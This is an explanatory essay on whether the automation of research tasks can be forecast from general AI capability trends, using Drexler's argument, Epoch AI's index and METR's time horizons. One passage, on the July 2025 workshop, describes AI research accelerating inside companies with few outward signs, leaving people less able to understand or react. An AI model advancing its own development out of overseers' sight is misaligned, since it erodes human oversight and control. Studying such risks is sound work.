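# Predicting the automation of research tasks from general AI capability trends

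## The claim and the ideas needed to judge it

Research automation is the use of AI systems to do the work of scientists and engineers, such as reading papers, forming hypotheses, planning and running experiments, and interpreting the results. People have long speculated about it, mostly about machines that improve machines. I. J. Good, an early computer scientist, wrote in 1964 of an "intelligence explosion" that would follow the first machine smarter than its makers. AI companies now routinely use AI for parts of their own research, which raises the practical question of how much of what happens next anyone can predict.

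Eric Drexler, an engineer who wrote on nanotechnology before he turned to AI, discusses the automation of research in *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, an essay he added to his newsletter some time after 9 June 2025. He calls the developments he describes "predictable, not in detail, but in outline". He argues that anyone who expects AI to match people across technical fields, and later to overtake them, should also expect it to gradually take over research tasks such as literature review, hypothesis generation and experimental design. He regards this as settled but leaves open when it will be complete.

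Drexler expects AI to remove research chores one after another, not to arrive as a single machine that rewrites itself. Each removal makes the next a little easier. His example is automatic differentiation, which is ordinary software. Training a neural network requires knowing how its error changes when each of its adjustable numbers changes, and researchers once derived those formulas by hand for every new family of models. Theano, a programming tool, automated the algebra, which let many more people do work that had required a specialist.

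The idea predates the essay. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a talk given in London, Drexler (2018) described research and development as a collection of fairly narrow technical tasks, all of them open to automation. Drexler (2019) then put the claim into a three-line argument in a long report of the same title, and added that the argument assumes nothing about the pace or order in which the tasks are automated. The later essay's three examples appear roughly in the order a researcher meets them, but the argument does not imply that they will be automated in that order or at any particular pace.

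People who plan research would act differently if they believed Drexler. In *The Strategic Calculus of AI R&D Automation*, the sequel to the essay, he advises them to pursue important goals even when these are hard at present, because the goals will get easier without becoming less important. An outline is enough for that decision, but it is much less useful to a laboratory head who has to choose this year between hiring two data analysts and buying a microscope.

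The concern for governments is that the automation of AI research could take them by surprise. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop of AI researchers, forecasters and policy experts. The participants could imagine AI research speeding up enormously inside companies, with few outward signs until the resulting systems were deployed. By then, people would understand less of the research and have less time to react. The participants disagreed about how likely this is, but most thought it plausible enough to prepare for. In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, the policy writer Dean Ball tells policymakers to stop debating whether AI research will become automated and to ask how. If Ball is right, policymakers most need details of how automation will happen, which Drexler does not offer to predict.

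### The steps of a study

David Owen (2024), in *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, asked eight AI researchers about their daily work. In Epoch AI's full report of the interviews, he sorted their answers into six areas that correspond to these research steps: reading the literature, proposing hypotheses, designing experiments, running them, analysing results and writing up.

One of the test problems that Owen showed the researchers is a good example. Most language models rely on a mechanism called attention, which in its plain form compares every word of a passage with every other word. A passage of *n* words takes about *n*² comparisons, so 4,000 words take about 16 million. Sparse attention skips most of these pairs. If each word is compared with only 250 others, 4,000 words take one million comparisons. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a small language model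 still works well enough with sparse attention.

The researcher first reads about which pairs other people have skipped, in models of what size, and how much accuracy they lost. The researcher then forms a hypothesis, for example that a model limited to the nearest 250 words will answer short questions as well as before but fail when the answer lies far back in the text. To design a fair test, the researcher must give the original model the same extra training as the altered one and repeat each run from several random starting points, since two runs of identical code rarely end with identical scores. Running the experiment means writing the new attention code, starting the training, monitoring it and looking for bugs. In the analysis, the researcher may find that the sparse model scores one point lower and must decide whether that gap is larger than the usual variation between runs. Finally,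 the researcher writes the paper.

These steps take very different amounts of time. The people Owen interviewed thought that forming hypotheses was vital but quick, and that coding and debugging were slow, even for senior people. They disagreed about how much work automating this problem would save. One had spent at least a month on variants of sparse attention and thought that an AI able to do such work would take over 60% of the job. Another thought it would save hours or days in a project of several months. A forecaster could therefore correctly predict that AI will master a task but badly misjudge how much that matters.

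AI systems already work through studies of roughly this size. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) describes The AI Scientist, a system that builds up a list of ideas in a chosen area of machine learning, searches a database of papers and drops any idea too close to existing work. It then runs experiments, keeping notes in a lab-style journal, and writes a paper, which an automated reviewer assesses. In this system, most of the reading comes after the hypothesis. Human researchers also move back and forth between steps, so the six steps are better understood as kinds of work than as a fixed sequence.

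The boundaries between steps are a matter of convention too. *A Survey of AI Scientists* (2025) also divides research into six stages, but two of them concern writing and none is set aside for analysis. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) puts coding, execution and analysis into one stage and gives tables and figures their own. A count of the steps AI has automated therefore means little unless the reader knows how the steps were defined.

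Another example is a small study in a wet laboratory, where researchers work with liquids and living cultures. A biologist suspects that yeast without a certain gene survives heat less well. The reading, the hypothesis and the paper are desk work, as before. So is most of the design, although the biologist has to know which strains are in the freezer and whether the incubator holds its temperature. But to run the experiment, someone must grow the yeast, heat it, spread it on plates and wait two or three days for colonies big enough to count. The analysis becomes computer work only after a person or camera has counted the colonies.

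Machines can do the manual work of research in particular cases. AI Engineer's *Autoresearch and automated experimentation* describes how, in 2020, Benjamin Burger and colleagues in Liverpool connected laboratory instruments to a mobile robot and to software that chose each new batch of mixtures based on earlier results. The researchers still supplied the hypotheses, which determined the ten ingredients or conditions the system could vary. A robotic system for yeast research also depended on a lot of equipment that people had built for it, and a better language model does not come with such equipment.

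### Automation and assistance

A step such as "running experiments" is too broad for a forecast that can be checked. Economists who study automation break jobs into tasks, usually with O*NET, a database of about 1,000 American occupations. The research group Epoch AI points out in *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) that the database's entry for computer research scientists is too vague to be useful, and it has drawn up its own list of more than sixty tasks from the work of leading AI companies. A research task here is about as large as monitoring a training run, which means watching a model while it trains, catching faults and getting the run back on course.

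Epoch AI also rate each task from 0 to 5 by how much of it current AI does. For the monitoring of a run, the ratings might look like this in practice:

| Rating | What the AI contributes | An engineer monitoring a training run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Watches the error curve alone |
| 1 | Occasional convenience | Asks a chatbot what an error message means |
| 2 | Speeds up parts; the person drives and reviews everything | Reads an AI summary of the night's logs, then investigates |
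| 3 | Does large chunks under close direction | Has the AI trace a fault to a bad batch of data, then picks the remedy |
| 4 | Does most of the task from a broad request; the person supervises and approves | Wakes to a diagnosis and a proposed restart, and approves it |
| 5 | Does the task end to end with little or no human work | Finds the run finished, with a note that it failed and recovered at 3 a.m. |

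Automation here means level 5, the last row. Levels 1 to 4 are assistance, where the AI speeds up a task that a person still directs and checks. The gap between 4 and 5 is larger than it looks. At 4, the broken run sits idle until the engineer wakes up, and one engineer can approve only so many restarts. At 5, the number of runs no longer depends on the number of engineers. Epoch AI's staff assigned their ratings by judgement and admit that these are quite subjective, so a task's move from 3 to 4 may be partly due to the rater.

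Other writers use the word more loosely. Toner and colleagues count any use of AI that accelerates AI research as automation. They don't separate helping a researcher from replacing one because, they argue, real work mixes the two. That is reasonable for a workshop report, but it means two people can agree that "AI research is being automated" while one is thinking of row 2 and the other of row 5.

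Ratings 4 and 5 usually require an agent, an AI model that takes many actions in a row with tools, such as running code or searching files, to reach a goal. Drexler remarked in his 2018 talk that nobody has a sharp definition of the word, and he used it for a system that has goals, makes plans and interacts with the world. A system that reads the logs, edits the code and restarts the run is clearly an agent, while a chatbot that explains an error message is not much of one.

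Researchers compare such systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The sparse-attention study could become a benchmark task if somebody fixed the starting code, the model and the time allowed, and scored the result by accuracy and speed. This would remove some of the difficulty, because the person who writes the task has already chosen the question and decided what counts as success. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, says in its *AI R&D Evaluation Report* that its test problems are smaller than those in real research engineering, with clearer objectives and quicker feedback.

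General capability is how well a system does across many kinds of task. Forecasters usually reduce it to one number, either an index computed from many benchmarks or the length of task that an AI can finish, and extrapolate the trend. Epoch AI compares this habit to searching under the streetlight, because forecasters extrapolate what is easy to measure and leave out the messier parts of research, such as running five projects at once with no clear criterion of success.

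### Why most of the evidence is about AI research

AI R&D is the research and engineering that produce better AI systems. Toner and colleagues include data collection, new training methods and chip design, but exclude the use of AI in fields such as drug discovery or materials science. Most measurements of research automation come from AI R&D, for reasons largely unrelated to whether it is typical of science.

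AI research draws attention partly because it is convenient to study. *Evaluating AI Agents on Real-World Research Experimentation Tasks* (2025), the paper on the EXP-Bench benchmark, notes that AI research is largely digital. An agent can therefore carry a study from hypothesis to result without physical work, and a computer can often score the outcome. AI research also draws attention because better AI might speed up the development of still better AI. And the companies that build the models can observe their own staff using them. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as the average for 2021 to 2025. OpenAI has published an account of how its own research team uses coding agents, and the programmer Simon Willison (2026), commenting on it, writes that this way of working took off there in 2026.

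Both companies evidently use AI heavily, but we can't tell from the amount of code shipped how many tasks have reached row 5. The accounts also come from firms that sell the tools and choose what to publish; Toner and colleagues call the public record patchy and voluntary. The same workshop report gives a reason to expect AI research to be automated sooner than other fields. AI researchers know the models' strengths and weaknesses firsthand, and they build and adjust new models with their own work in mind. Biologists have neither advantage, and they also have to wait for yeast to grow. AI research is therefore closer to a best case for the other sciences than to an average one.

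At the end of 2026, the leading models work as agents and do a growing share of the development work at the companies that make them. According to Jack Clark's newsletter, one AI system has proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in quantum computing theory, and improved the result twice before the final version passed the proof checker Lean. But Anthropic writes that AI cannot yet design and develop its own successor without people.

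To get from facts like these to a forecast about research tasks, and to find out whether the forecast is any good, one has to:

1. state the argument with its premises in the open, so that evidence could count against it;
2. measure general capability and extend the trend;
3. work out what a general score implies for one particular research task;
4. compare the prediction with the evidence on literature review and hypothesis generation;
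5. compare it with the evidence on experiments, at the computer and at the bench;
6. compare it with the evidence on whole projects, where the steps have to fit together;
7. allow for what lies between a capable AI and faster research, above all bottlenecks, meaning steps whose slowness holds up the whole however fast the others become;
8. look at how earlier forecasts have fared, and settle how much of the outline, and how much of the detail, deserves belief.

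## What the argument shows and what it assumes

Drexler's conditional claim in *The Reality of Recursive Improvement* becomes a short argument once its premises are written out.

1. AI will match people across technical domains.
2. The steps of research, such as reviewing the literature, proposing hypotheses and designing experiments, are tasks in those domains.
3. Therefore, AI will be able to do the steps of research.

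The argument is valid, so if both premises are true, the conclusion must be true. But it is close to circular. Technical work includes research, so nobody can be sure that AI will match people across technical domains without first being sure that it will design good experiments. A biologist who doubts the conclusion will doubt the first premise for the same reason.

A looser reading of "match" avoids the circular reasoning, but then the conclusion no longer follows. Suppose a forecaster scores an AI on ten technical tasks, on a scale where a human expert gets 100 on each. The AI gets 120 on nine of them and 0 on choosing a research question. Its average is 108, so it matches the expert on average, but it cannot choose a research question at all. The forecaster could establish this kind of match without looking closely at research, but it does not guarantee that the AI can do any particular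 research task. When forecasters switch between the two readings, their conclusion seems both certain and informative.

The phrase "technical domains" is also ambiguous. Spreading yeast on a plate takes training, but people may disagree about whether it belongs to a technical domain in Drexler's sense. A forecaster has to list the tasks that count before seeing which ones AI fails at, because otherwise they could dismiss any failure as outside the forecast.

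The deductive argument can't settle whether AI will match people, but it is still useful to those who accept its premises and haven't thought through what follows. Drexler wrote for such readers in 2019. His version assumes "by hypothesis" that AI will enable the gradual automation of all human tasks. It follows that AI will enable the automation of the remaining tasks of AI research, since those are human tasks too. He thought this relatively uncontroversial, but many people who expected very capable AI also thought rapid self-improvement would require an agent that could rewrite itself. Drexler could show them that their own beliefs implied an earlier and more ordinary route to it. A research director is inconsistent in the same way if they expect AI to match the laboratory's staff by 2030 but plan to hire as many people as ever in 2035.

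### Reasoning from measured tasks to unmeasured ones

Most people who expect AI to match human experts do so because they have watched it improve. Their reasoning is inductive:

1. As general capability has risen, AI has improved on the tasks that people have measured.
2. A research task that nobody has measured resembles those tasks in whatever made the improvement possible.
3. So AI will probably improve on the unmeasured task too, if general capability keeps rising.

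This version of the argument isn't circular, because the evidence comes from one set of tasks and the conclusion concerns another. For the same reason, the conclusion can be wrong even when the premises are true. The argument is stronger for some tasks than for others. If AI has become better at reading logs, writing code and finding bugs, it is reasonable to expect it to improve at monitoring a training run, which consists largely of those activities. Those improvements are weaker evidence that AI will become good at deciding what a laboratory should study next year.

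The inference works only if progress is broad. Chess programs overtook the best human players in the 1990s and kept improving, but those gains were specific to chess and provided no evidence about literature reviews. Language models provide better evidence, since a single model does many tasks and a new version is often better at most of them. However, Drexler observes that even an ideal, fully general learning algorithm would only make it possible to learn a given skill. Because time, information and computing power are limited, someone has to choose what the system learns. If developers concentrate on programming, an overall score could rise for years while performance on some parts of research hardly improves.

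The measured tasks must also resemble the unmeasured ones, and there are reasons to doubt that they do. *Measuring what matters* (Bean, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading AI conferences and concluded that very few test AI capabilities rigorously. When a test is not rigorous, it is unclear which ability has improved even on the measured tasks. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that benchmarks also rarely test whether a model can tell that a research idea is methodologically sound before anyone spends time and computing power on it.

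These gaps are probably not random, because the tasks that are easiest to score are also the easiest to train models on. Benchmarks may therefore leave out the hard-to-score tasks on which models improve more slowly. A forecast based on those benchmarks would then overestimate how quickly research tasks will be automated.

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) are unusually open about this premise in *TasteVal*. They measured how well models design experiments for eight set problems in AI research, each small enough to run on a single chip, with fast and reliable scoring. The leading companies run much larger experiments in parallel. To extend the results to them, Jaffe and Sherburn assumed what they call rate transfer, meaning that each point of general capability adds as much skill in the companies' research as on the eight problems. They also assumed that the ability to choose which problems to work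 on, which they did not measure, improves at the same rate. When they put their result into an existing forecasting model and assumed that the recent trend continues, the share of simulations in which better experimental choices alone make AI progress speed itself up rose from 51% to 88%. This large increase depends on rate transfer, which nobody has tested, and Jaffe and Sherburn call such results naive extrapolations, not forecasts.

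A list of tasks may also seem to leave out the work of coordinating them. The researcher in the sparse-attention study has to notice that a strange result calls for more reading, then change the design and drop half the planned runs. *The Reality of Recursive Improvement* replies that coordinating tools is itself a task. This is fair, and it leaves the deductive argument intact. But it gives the inductive argument one more task that differs from most of the measured ones, and AI's failures on open-ended projects suggest that this task is hard.

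Finally, a forecast of automation must assume that people will use AI for the tasks it can do. The 2019 argument concludes what AI will *enable*, whereas the later essay is about automation actually taking place. A laboratory may leave a capable system idle because it costs too much, because nobody trusts its results or because the rules require a human signature. Drexler gives a reason to expect this at the top of an organisation. In discussing markets and warfare, he argues that competition pushes people to hand over fast tactical decisions but gives them little reason to hand over strategic ones, where quality matters more than speed and people can assess an AI's advice before acting on it. Choosing a five-year research programme looks like a strategic decision. An AI might become better at it than any director and still only give advice, which would leave the task at level 4 on Epoch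 AI's scale.

### The 2019 report

Drexler wrote *Reframing Superintelligence* as a series of shared documents between December 2016 and November 2018, largely in response to discussions among people working on AI safety. Many of these people imagined advanced AI much as I. J. Good had, as a single machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Drexler proposed an alternative called Comprehensive AI Services. A service is a task that a system does for somebody, such as translating a text or designing a spacecraft. On this view, general intelligence is a property of the whole collection of services, including the service of developing new ones.

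Research and development matters so much in this scheme because it produces new services. Drexler could already point to programs that tuned the settings of neural networks, found better training rules or designed parts of the networks. In each case, people had to define the search space, the set of options the program could choose from. For example, a program might try every number of layers between 2 and 50, but it could not replace layers with something else. Drexler expected people to go on defining new search spaces and making the fundamental innovations "for some time to come". He thought that even narrow automation could greatly speed up the testing of their ideas. He expected human work to shift over time from technical implementation towards describing tasks and evaluating results.

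The report predicted that automation would spread piece by piece through the existing organisation of research. This was a fairly safe prediction, because it was already happening. The prediction about human work was riskier. AI might have become good at suggesting research projects long before it could carry them out, leaving people to do the programming. So far Drexler has been right, at least in AI research. Anthropic reports that its staff still supply the goal in engineering work but no longer need to supply the method.

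Drexler did not commit to a pace or order of automation. Even his phrase "for some time to come" has no deadline, so no event could have refuted it. He also did not foresee large language models. The report appeared a month before OpenAI presented GPT-2, an early example, and it emphasises specialised components that work together. In the later essay, he describes language models as general interfaces that write code, use tools and help train other models. His forecast still held because it did not depend on any particular technology. But it would not have helped anyone in 2019 predict whether AI would learn to write training code or to review literature first.

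### Direction, order and date

"Predictable in outline" can mean at least three things. It can mean that we can predict only the direction, which is that AI will do more of the steps of research as it becomes more capable. It can mean that we can also predict the order in which AI will become able to do those steps, or both the order and the rough dates. In the examples below, level 5 on Epoch AI's scale means full automation.

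| Strength | Example of a forecast | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | As general capability rises over the next two years, more research tasks reach level 5 | General capability rises strongly for two years, but AI takes over no further tasks |
| Order | AI monitors training runs without help before it chooses research questions without help | A laboratory leaves its choice of questions to AI while its engineers still have to watch the runs |
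| Date | By March 2028, AI carries out whole studies in machine learning without human direction | March 2028 passes and such studies still need a person to direct them |

Drexler's argument supports only a forecast of direction, that more research tasks will be automated if general AI capability keeps rising. If capability stopped rising, a lack of further automation would not refute the forecast. The forecast would be wrong if AI kept getting better at examinations, games and short programming problems while the daily work of researchers stayed the same.

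Predicting the order in which research tasks will be automated requires a theory of what makes a task hard for AI, which a single general capability score doesn't provide. The usual guess is that tasks with fixed goals and quickly checked results will come first. OpenAI's plans follow this order. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) describes the company's aim as an automated AI researcher. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* describes the stage before that, an automated "research intern" that OpenAI announced it had achieved in September 2026. The intern carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days.

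The order in which research tasks are automated may differ between sciences. In the sparse-attention study, running the experiment means writing and starting code, which AI already does. In the yeast study, someone has to handle the cultures, so AI may well design such experiments for years before any machine in an ordinary laboratory can run them. Forecasts of the order should therefore specify the field.

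Dates are the most useful forecasts and the easiest to get wrong. A forecaster has to estimate how fast capability will grow, how much of it the task requires and how long people will take to adopt the result, and the errors in these estimates add up. OpenAI has set March 2028 as its target for the automated researcher, which is specific enough to be proved wrong if someone other than OpenAI defines success beforehand.

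The rate of growth has already changed once in recent years. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single number that Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks, began to rise 90% faster in April 2024. At the new rate, a gain that would have taken four years on the earlier trend takes about two. Growth could also be slower than expected. *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay on the Interconnects site, grants that AI models will become central to their own development but predicts that friction and growing complexity will keep progress closer to a straight line than to an exponential curve. If the first year brings one unit of progress, a straight line gives five units after five years, while a rate that doubles every year gives 31. People who disagree about the rate can still accept the same forecast of direction.

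### The dispute over research judgement

Research judgement, often called research taste, is skill in choosing which questions, experiments and results matter. The inductive argument is weakest for judgement, which is hard to score and differs from most of what benchmarks measure. If AI's judgement improves along with its other skills, the forecast of direction applies to all of research. If it doesn't, AI may take over every research task except deciding what to do.

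Anthropic's in-house institute suggests that taste "might be just another AI capability", one that AI systems fail at for a while and then master. It cites earlier examples, such as explaining why a joke is funny and solving linguistic riddles. It adds that every capability the company can measure has so far followed the same upward curve, including ones as loosely defined as code quality. These precedents are some evidence, but they include only skills that AI has since acquired or that somebody has found a way to measure, so they would leave out any skill that AI still lacks and nobody can measure.

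A better reason is that much of judgement may be ordinary prediction. A researcher who picks a good experiment has usually guessed well what each option would show, how long it would take and whether somebody has tried it before. A model could learn to make such guesses from the many examples in records of past research. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) describes a model trained on citations to judge papers. It improved with more data and greater size, and it also worked on papers from later years and from fields outside its training. Citations partly reflect fashion, so the model may have learned what scientists notice more than what is worth doing. Its developers also trained it specifically to judge papers, so the result is stronger evidence that AI can learn some form of judgement than that judgement will improve without such training as models become more capable. A forecast based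 on the general trend depends on judgement improving without that training, or on developers continuing to provide it.

Anthropic concedes that more computing power and data might not produce the judgement that separates a great researcher from a competent one. In that case, progress would require a new idea, perhaps a replacement for the Transformer, the design behind today's leading models.

The best reason to take this seriously is that feedback on research directions is scarce. Present training works well where there are many examples or a quick check, such as running a program's tests. It may take years to find out whether a research direction was a good choice. Even then, nobody learns what the rejected directions would have produced, and the literature includes few abandoned projects. A model trained on this record could learn to propose work that looks like successful research without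 learning to recognise what will succeed next.

But human scientists face the same scarcity, and some develop excellent judgement from a few dozen projects and the advice of colleagues. The dispute largely depends on whether they learn from sparse experience in a way that present training cannot reproduce, or whether most of their judgement is well-applied general knowledge, which models are acquiring anyway.

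Early measurements give some support to each side. Jaffe and Sherburn found that skill at designing experiments rises with general capability. However, *IdeaTaste* (2026) reports that even much larger groups of AI agents level off well below human research communities in matching the ideas those communities pursue.

A good test would follow several generations of models that nobody had trained specifically for research judgement. If their research choices improved in step with their general scores, that would favour the view that judgement is a skill like the others. If their choices stayed poor while their programming, mathematics and reading kept improving, that would suggest the training lacked something. The evidence for this would be especially strong if a new training method then closed the gap without much change in the models' other abilities.

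The models would have to choose before anyone knew the results, since they may have read about published experiments. Someone would also have to run the rejected options, or there would be nothing to compare the choices with. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) did this on a small scale. Six models proposed and ranked experiments based on recent papers, and a separate system then attempted all 415, including the lowest-ranked. This is feasible for small computer experiments. Testing the choice of a research programme this way would mean funding the programmes that the AI and the human experts had each turned down and waiting years for the outcome.

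Much of research could change before such a test was complete. Anthropic argues that AI would speed up its work considerably even if its models never developed good taste, because most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, while ideas as important as the Transformer arrive years apart. In that case, people would spend most of their time setting directions, and each would oversee far more work than before. The argument is more convincing for AI research, where trying another variant often means starting another run, than for fields where each attempt takes a season or a clinical trial.

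## Measuring general capability and extending the trend

Checking a forecast, even one that predicts only the direction of change, requires showing that general capability rose. Forecasters usually measure general capability by the computing power used to train a model, an index built from test results, or the length of the tasks a model can finish.

Computing power here means the number of calculations that a company's chips perform during training. It is convenient for forecasting because companies order chips and build data centres well in advance. But researchers keep finding methods that get more skill from the same number of calculations, so a forecaster who watched only computing power would miss part of the progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses models' test results to estimate how quickly those methods improve. Figures for computing power are also hard to get.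 Epoch AI has much less of this data for closed models, which their developers don't release for download. The shortage is worst for recent closed models, which include those most likely to automate research.

### An index built from many tests

No single benchmark can track progress for long, because strong models all score near 100% on one easy enough to separate weak models, and weak models all score near zero on one hard enough to separate strong models. Epoch AI's *Overview* explains that the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids this problem by combining 41 benchmarks into one scale. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing pupils who sat different papers. Suppose one model has taken an easy benchmark and a medium one, and another model has taken the medium one and a hard one. Their scores on the medium benchmark show which model is stronger and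 by how much. That difference can then be used to work out how much harder the hard benchmark is than the easy one.

Each model has a capability, C. Each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. Epoch AI's *Methodology* relates them like this:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

If C equals D, the exponent is zero and the expected score is 50%. The score follows an S-shaped curve, approaching 100% as C rises above D and zero as C falls below it. The slope determines how sharply the score changes with C. Epoch AI compares WeirdML, a test of machine-learning programming on unusual problems, with ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI a slope of 0.21. A model with a capability of 150 should score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI. A model needs to gain about 35 points of capability to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML,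 but only about 13 on ARC-AGI.

Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by searching for combinations that would make the observed scores likely. This gives a range of plausible values for each quantity. For each model, Epoch AI publishes the average of this range and an interval that should contain the true value with 90% probability. The fit uses only benchmark scores, not release dates, so the index's rise over time is not built into the method.

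The scale has no maximum, and the size of a point is arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and all other scores are relative to those two.

In Mantell and Stewart (2026), *The Epoch Brief*, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place on 23 October 2026 with 169 points. GPT-6.1 Sol had 168, and Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 had 166. The best score had risen by 19 points since GPT-5 appeared in August 2025, a little over 14 months earlier, or about 16 points a year. This rate is a rough guide because it is based on only two data points. At that rate, if a model scored 50% on both WeirdML and ARC-AGI, its successor a year later would score about 78% on WeirdML and 97% on ARC-AGI.

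Models' scores change when Epoch AI updates the index. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports 166 points for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. Both scores were two or three points higher in the October list, a difference equal to about two months of progress. A forecaster should therefore take all the scores from the same edition of the index.

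The main weakness of the index is that a score doesn't correspond to any particular ability. Nobody can tell from a score of 169 whether the model can monitor a training run. A single score can also hide differences between domains. In Lee's breakdown, GPT-6 Astra scored 170 on mathematics and 164 on software engineering. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have since taken the top of the index, but *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that neither met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on tasks from the employees' own work.

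### How METR derives a time horizon

The time horizon measures an AI's capability in familiar units of time. It is the length of task that an AI completes with a stated success rate, measured by how long a skilled person needs to do the task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how the organisation calculates it.

METR first collects tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a program can mark as passed or failed. The task set it used for most of 2026 has 228 tasks, which take from a few seconds to more than a day. METR then pays professionals with about five years' experience to do the tasks as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. For 29% of the tasks, however, METR had no usable timings and relied on an expert's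 estimate (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*).

Next, the AI attempts every task several times. METR fits a curve to the results, which can be written as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the length of the task, and h and β are numbers that METR estimates separately for each AI. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. This is the same S-shaped curve as in the ECI, with the logarithm of the horizon in place of the model's capability and the logarithm of the task's length in place of the difficulty.

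β measures how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. It also determines the horizon at other success rates. For 80%, (t/h)^β has to equal one quarter, so the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). If h is 12 hours and β is 0.6, the 80% horizon is about 71 minutes, so an AI that completes half of all 12-hour tasks may fail one in five tasks that take little more than an hour.

The time horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, though it is often misread as the time an AI can work without help. The AI is usually several times faster than a person on the tasks it completes. The 50% chance of success is an average over tasks of that length, and the chance on a particular task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at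 another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Task lengths are based on people who are new to the project. Someone who has maintained a program for years might fix a bug in 20 minutes that would take METR's contractor two hours.

### The newest estimates

The 228 tasks are nearly too easy to measure the strongest models. In a note on its statistical assumptions, METR (2026) estimated a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) gives the 95% confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview then reached "at least 16 hours", with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only 5 of the tasks take people 16 hours or longer, and none takes more than 30. To locate the 50% point, METR needs tasks that the model fails about as often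 as it passes. It has hardly any for the strongest models, so their estimates depend heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. METR labels all measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents a new set of tasks that METR released on 20 November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the added tasks as more open-ended and much longer by METR's estimates. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports that on these tasks, GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish work that takes a person about a week, and the time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months.

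Having several professionals each spend a week or more on the same task is expensive, so the longest tasks are the most likely to have estimated lengths instead of measured ones. When METR compared such estimates with actual timings on its earlier tasks, 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four of the true length, so a task labelled as 40 hours could easily take 10.

### From 12 hours to a working month

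To predict when an AI will complete half of all month-long tasks of the kind METR uses, a forecaster can start from Claude Opus 4.6's horizon of 12 hours. A working month is about 167 hours (a twelfth of a working year of about 2,000 hours), so the horizon has to grow by a factor of 167/12, or 13.9, which is 3.8 doublings.

The date depends on how long each doubling takes. Anthropic puts the recent doubling time at about four months and the earlier one at seven. The 3.8 doublings would take 15 months at the recent rate and 27 months at the earlier one. The table repeats the calculation for both ends of the confidence interval and for a success rate of 80%.

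| Horizon in February 2026 | Doublings to 167 hours | If doubling takes 4 months | If doubling takes 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours (50% success, best estimate) | 3.8 | 15 months: May 2027 | 27 months: May 2028 |
| 5.3 hours (50% success, lower end) | 5.0 | 20 months: October 2027 | 35 months: January 2029 |
| 66 hours (50% success, upper end) | 1.3 | 5 months: July 2026 | 9 months: November 2026 |
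| About 70 minutes (80% success) | 7.2 | 29 months: July 2028 | 50 months: April 2030 |

The interval for a single model, 5.3 to 66 hours, spans 3.6 doublings, almost as many as the whole extrapolation from 12 hours to a working month. Later results narrow the interval by lowering its upper end. If the true figure had been 66 hours, AI would have reached month-long tasks by November 2026 even on the slower trend, but METR's new tests put the best models at about a week.

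The new tests also help to choose between the two doubling times. By October 2026, eight months after Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon would have reached 48 hours with a four-month doubling time and 26 hours with a seven-month one. The new tests' result, a working week of 40 hours, is closer to the faster trend, though the comparison is rough because the two sets of tasks differ. Starting from 40 hours with the new doubling time of 3.6 months, the 2.1 doublings needed would take between seven and eight months. That gives a date in late spring 2027, almost the same as the February calculation.

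The last row matters more to a laboratory that wants to hand over work without checking everything. On METR's curve, Claude Opus 4.6 has an 80% horizon of a little over an hour. The 80% trend has risen about as fast as the 50% trend, so the forecaster can use the same doubling times, but the 80% horizon has to grow more to reach the same task length. On the faster trend, AI reaches an 80% success rate on month-long tasks about 14 months after it reaches 50%.

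This row is less certain than the others. METR estimates both horizons from one curve with only two parameters, and METR (2026) warns that an AI's 80% horizon can fall when it gets better at very hard tasks. Other reasonable curves give an 80% horizon up to twice as long, which would bring the date forward by up to one doubling time. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* instead estimates an 80% horizon about a tenth as long as METR's, using a statistical model that allows for large differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length. But a statistician who works with METR replied that his similar model had produced 80% horizons twice as long as METR's. He suspected that the post had mistaken errors in the estimated task lengths for real differences in difficulty. The two analyses differ by a factor of about 20, or 17 months on the faster trend, so an 80% date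 needs a margin of a year or more on either side.

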